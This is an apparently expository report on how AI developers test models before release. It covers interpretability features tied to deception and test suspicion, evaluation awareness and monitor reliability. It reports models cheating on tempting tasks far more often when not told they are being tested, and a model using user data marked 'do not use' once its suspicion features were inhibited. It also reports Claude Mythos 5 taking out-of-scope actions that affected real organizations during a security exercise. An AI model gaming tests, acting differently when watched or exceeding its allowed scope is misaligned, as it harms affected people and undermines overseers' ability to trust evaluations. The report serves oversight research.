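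"Scaling Monosemanticity" describes sparse autoencoders with up to 34 million features, trained on Claude 3 Sonnet, a 2024 model. Some features responded to deception, power-seeking or dangerous content. Changing these features changed the model's output, so they had a causal role. Many features also responded to images, although the autoencoders were trained only on text. This is an encouraging sign that a feature's meaning can survive a large change in the data.

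But the team warned against reading too much into the existence of such features. A model needs some representation of lying to understand a novel about a liar, so having one does not mean the model will lie to its users. The set of features was also incomplete, and the team had no rigorous way to test whether the features faithfully captured the model's computations.

Later results also give reason for caution about generalization. Lee and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment in which a feature linked to refusing requests was found on chat-formatted text but failed to generalize to ordinary web text. A reviewer who saw only the chat-formatted text would have trusted the feature's label too much, as with the living-room feature that worked poorly in French.

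### Models that suspect a test

Behavioral tests have their own weakness when a model can recognize them, because the move from testing to real use is then a deployment shift that the model can detect. The model may behave well in every test and differently in real use, even if the tasks look alike to the developer.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

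A model's suspicion that it is being tested matters for an approval decision only if it changes what the model does. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small outside experiment run after the release of Claude Fable 5.2, which is the same model with stronger safeguards. The model cheated in 34% of runs on a task designed to tempt it into cheating. When the prompt began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behavior, the rate fell to 7%. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the same line hardly changed the rate, which went from 57% to 53%.

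The author calls the work very tentative, and it covers one task, chosen because it seemed likely to show an effect. Telling a model about a test may also affect it differently from letting it work out that there is one. Still, a developer who saw only the 7% figure would badly underestimate how often the model cheats on the same task when that line is removed.

Analyzing the model's internals can help here because it may detect suspicion that the model does not put into words. Researchers can also suppress the suspicion and see what the model does without it.

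### What system cards report from internal analysis

Developers publish the results of their pre-release tests in documents called system cards. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card*, from September 2025, describes an experiment on the model's internal features. The researchers found features, including one they labeled "fake or suspicious content", that became more active when the model faced artificial test scenarios. They then inhibited these features.

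In one scenario, the model had to train a content filter and could access user data marked "do not use". Normally, it left the data alone. With the suspicion feature inhibited, it used the data while acknowledging that this broke the rules. Across many scenarios, inhibiting such features made misbehavior more common. *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports a change of 0% to 8% in one set of results. In Anthropic's experiments, the misbehavior rate never exceeded that of the company's earlier models Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4.1.

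The same features were poor predictors of individual responses. The researchers sampled 10 responses from an earlier version of the model to each of 100 test prompts. Among the responses that didn't mention a test, the features only weakly distinguished misaligned responses from acceptable ones. The link was weaker still when they measured the features on the prompt alone. As with some components of Llama 3, the features had a causal role but were not good predictors.

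Both measurements also came from artificial scenarios. Anthropic acknowledges that even perfectly understanding how a model behaves in contrived tests would probably not be enough to be confident about how it behaves in the real world. It still recommends analyzing a model's internals as a standard part of safety testing before release, partly because this can expose differences between tests and real use.

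A newer method translates internal activity into sentences. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train one language model to describe a piece of activity $h$ in words and another to reconstruct the activity from the description. They measure the fraction of variance explained:

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \hat h \rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \bar h \rVert^2}$$

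Here $\hat h$ is the reconstruction and $\bar h$ is the average activity. A perfect description would score 1, and one no better than the average would score 0. The trained systems scored 0.6 to 0.8, so their reconstructions missed 20% to 40% of the variation. The score does not measure whether the description is true, and some descriptions contained false details about the text the model was reading.

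The method was useful in the audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release because it gave the researchers a specific claim, which they checked and confirmed. An early version of the model sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The descriptions suggested that the model thought the user was a native Russian speaker, which led the researchers to faulty training data in which someone had translated the prompts, but not the answers, into English.

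Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also compared test transcripts with real user traffic. The descriptions mentioned suspicion of a test more often on the test transcripts, as expected if the method detects such suspicion. This comparison checks the method against data from real use, but it doesn't test a forecast of how the model would behave.

By November 2026, Anthropic was reporting such measurements as scores. According to the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, quoted in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), 43% of audit transcripts contained internal evidence that awareness of a test had shaped a concrete choice. The figure for Mythos 5.1 was 35%. The post's main objection is that the card gives little indication of how much the awareness changed behavior, or in which direction.

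An approver would need to know how much suspecting a test changes a model's behavior. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model misbehaves in 2% of cases when it suspects a test and 10% when it doesn't. If it suspects a test in 43% of audit transcripts, the audit will find a misbehavior rate of 6.6%, while the rate in use could be 10%. If suspicion makes no difference, the audit rate needs no correction. An approver can't tell which is the case from the 43% alone.

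### Comparing the claims with later behavior

A system card published at release cannot include a check against the model's behavior after release. The most informative evidence for such a check so far comes from incidents in which models affected real systems during security tests.

In one of these tests, AISI asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately left internet access on, and the usual cybersecurity safeguards were off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs the model took actions outside the scope of the exercise that affected real people and organizations.

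AISI then recreated the situation in simulations. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* that the model often concluded on invalid grounds that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. An approver who excused bad behavior in a test because the model thought nothing was real would have relied on a poor explanation. The team recommends treating such behavior as important evidence of misalignment anyway.

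Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which its models entered outside systems. The company found the first three after scanning about 141,000 of its own transcripts. It found the fourth only in August, in transcripts that the first scan had missed. That incident happened in January 2026 and involved an early version of Opus 4.6. A later scan of about 481 million transcripts found no further cases of similar or worse severity.

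In its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its overall assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", and it attributes the change to greater uncertainty after the disclosed incidents. Observed behavior led to this revision, but the incidents don't directly test a forecast based on model internals, because they happened in security exercises and not in ordinary use.

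A developer could make a direct test possible by publishing a numerical forecast before release, for example that the model will use credentials it was not given in fewer than 1 in 1,000 sessions. If monitors then checked 3,000 randomly chosen sessions and found no cases, a true rate of 1 in 1,000 or more would be unlikely, because it would produce that result at most 5% of the time. Monitors that caught only half of the cases would need to check 6,000 sessions for the same confidence.

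The developer would therefore have to know how much its monitors miss, which may be getting harder to establish. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties monitors depend on are weakening, some faster than the team had expected.
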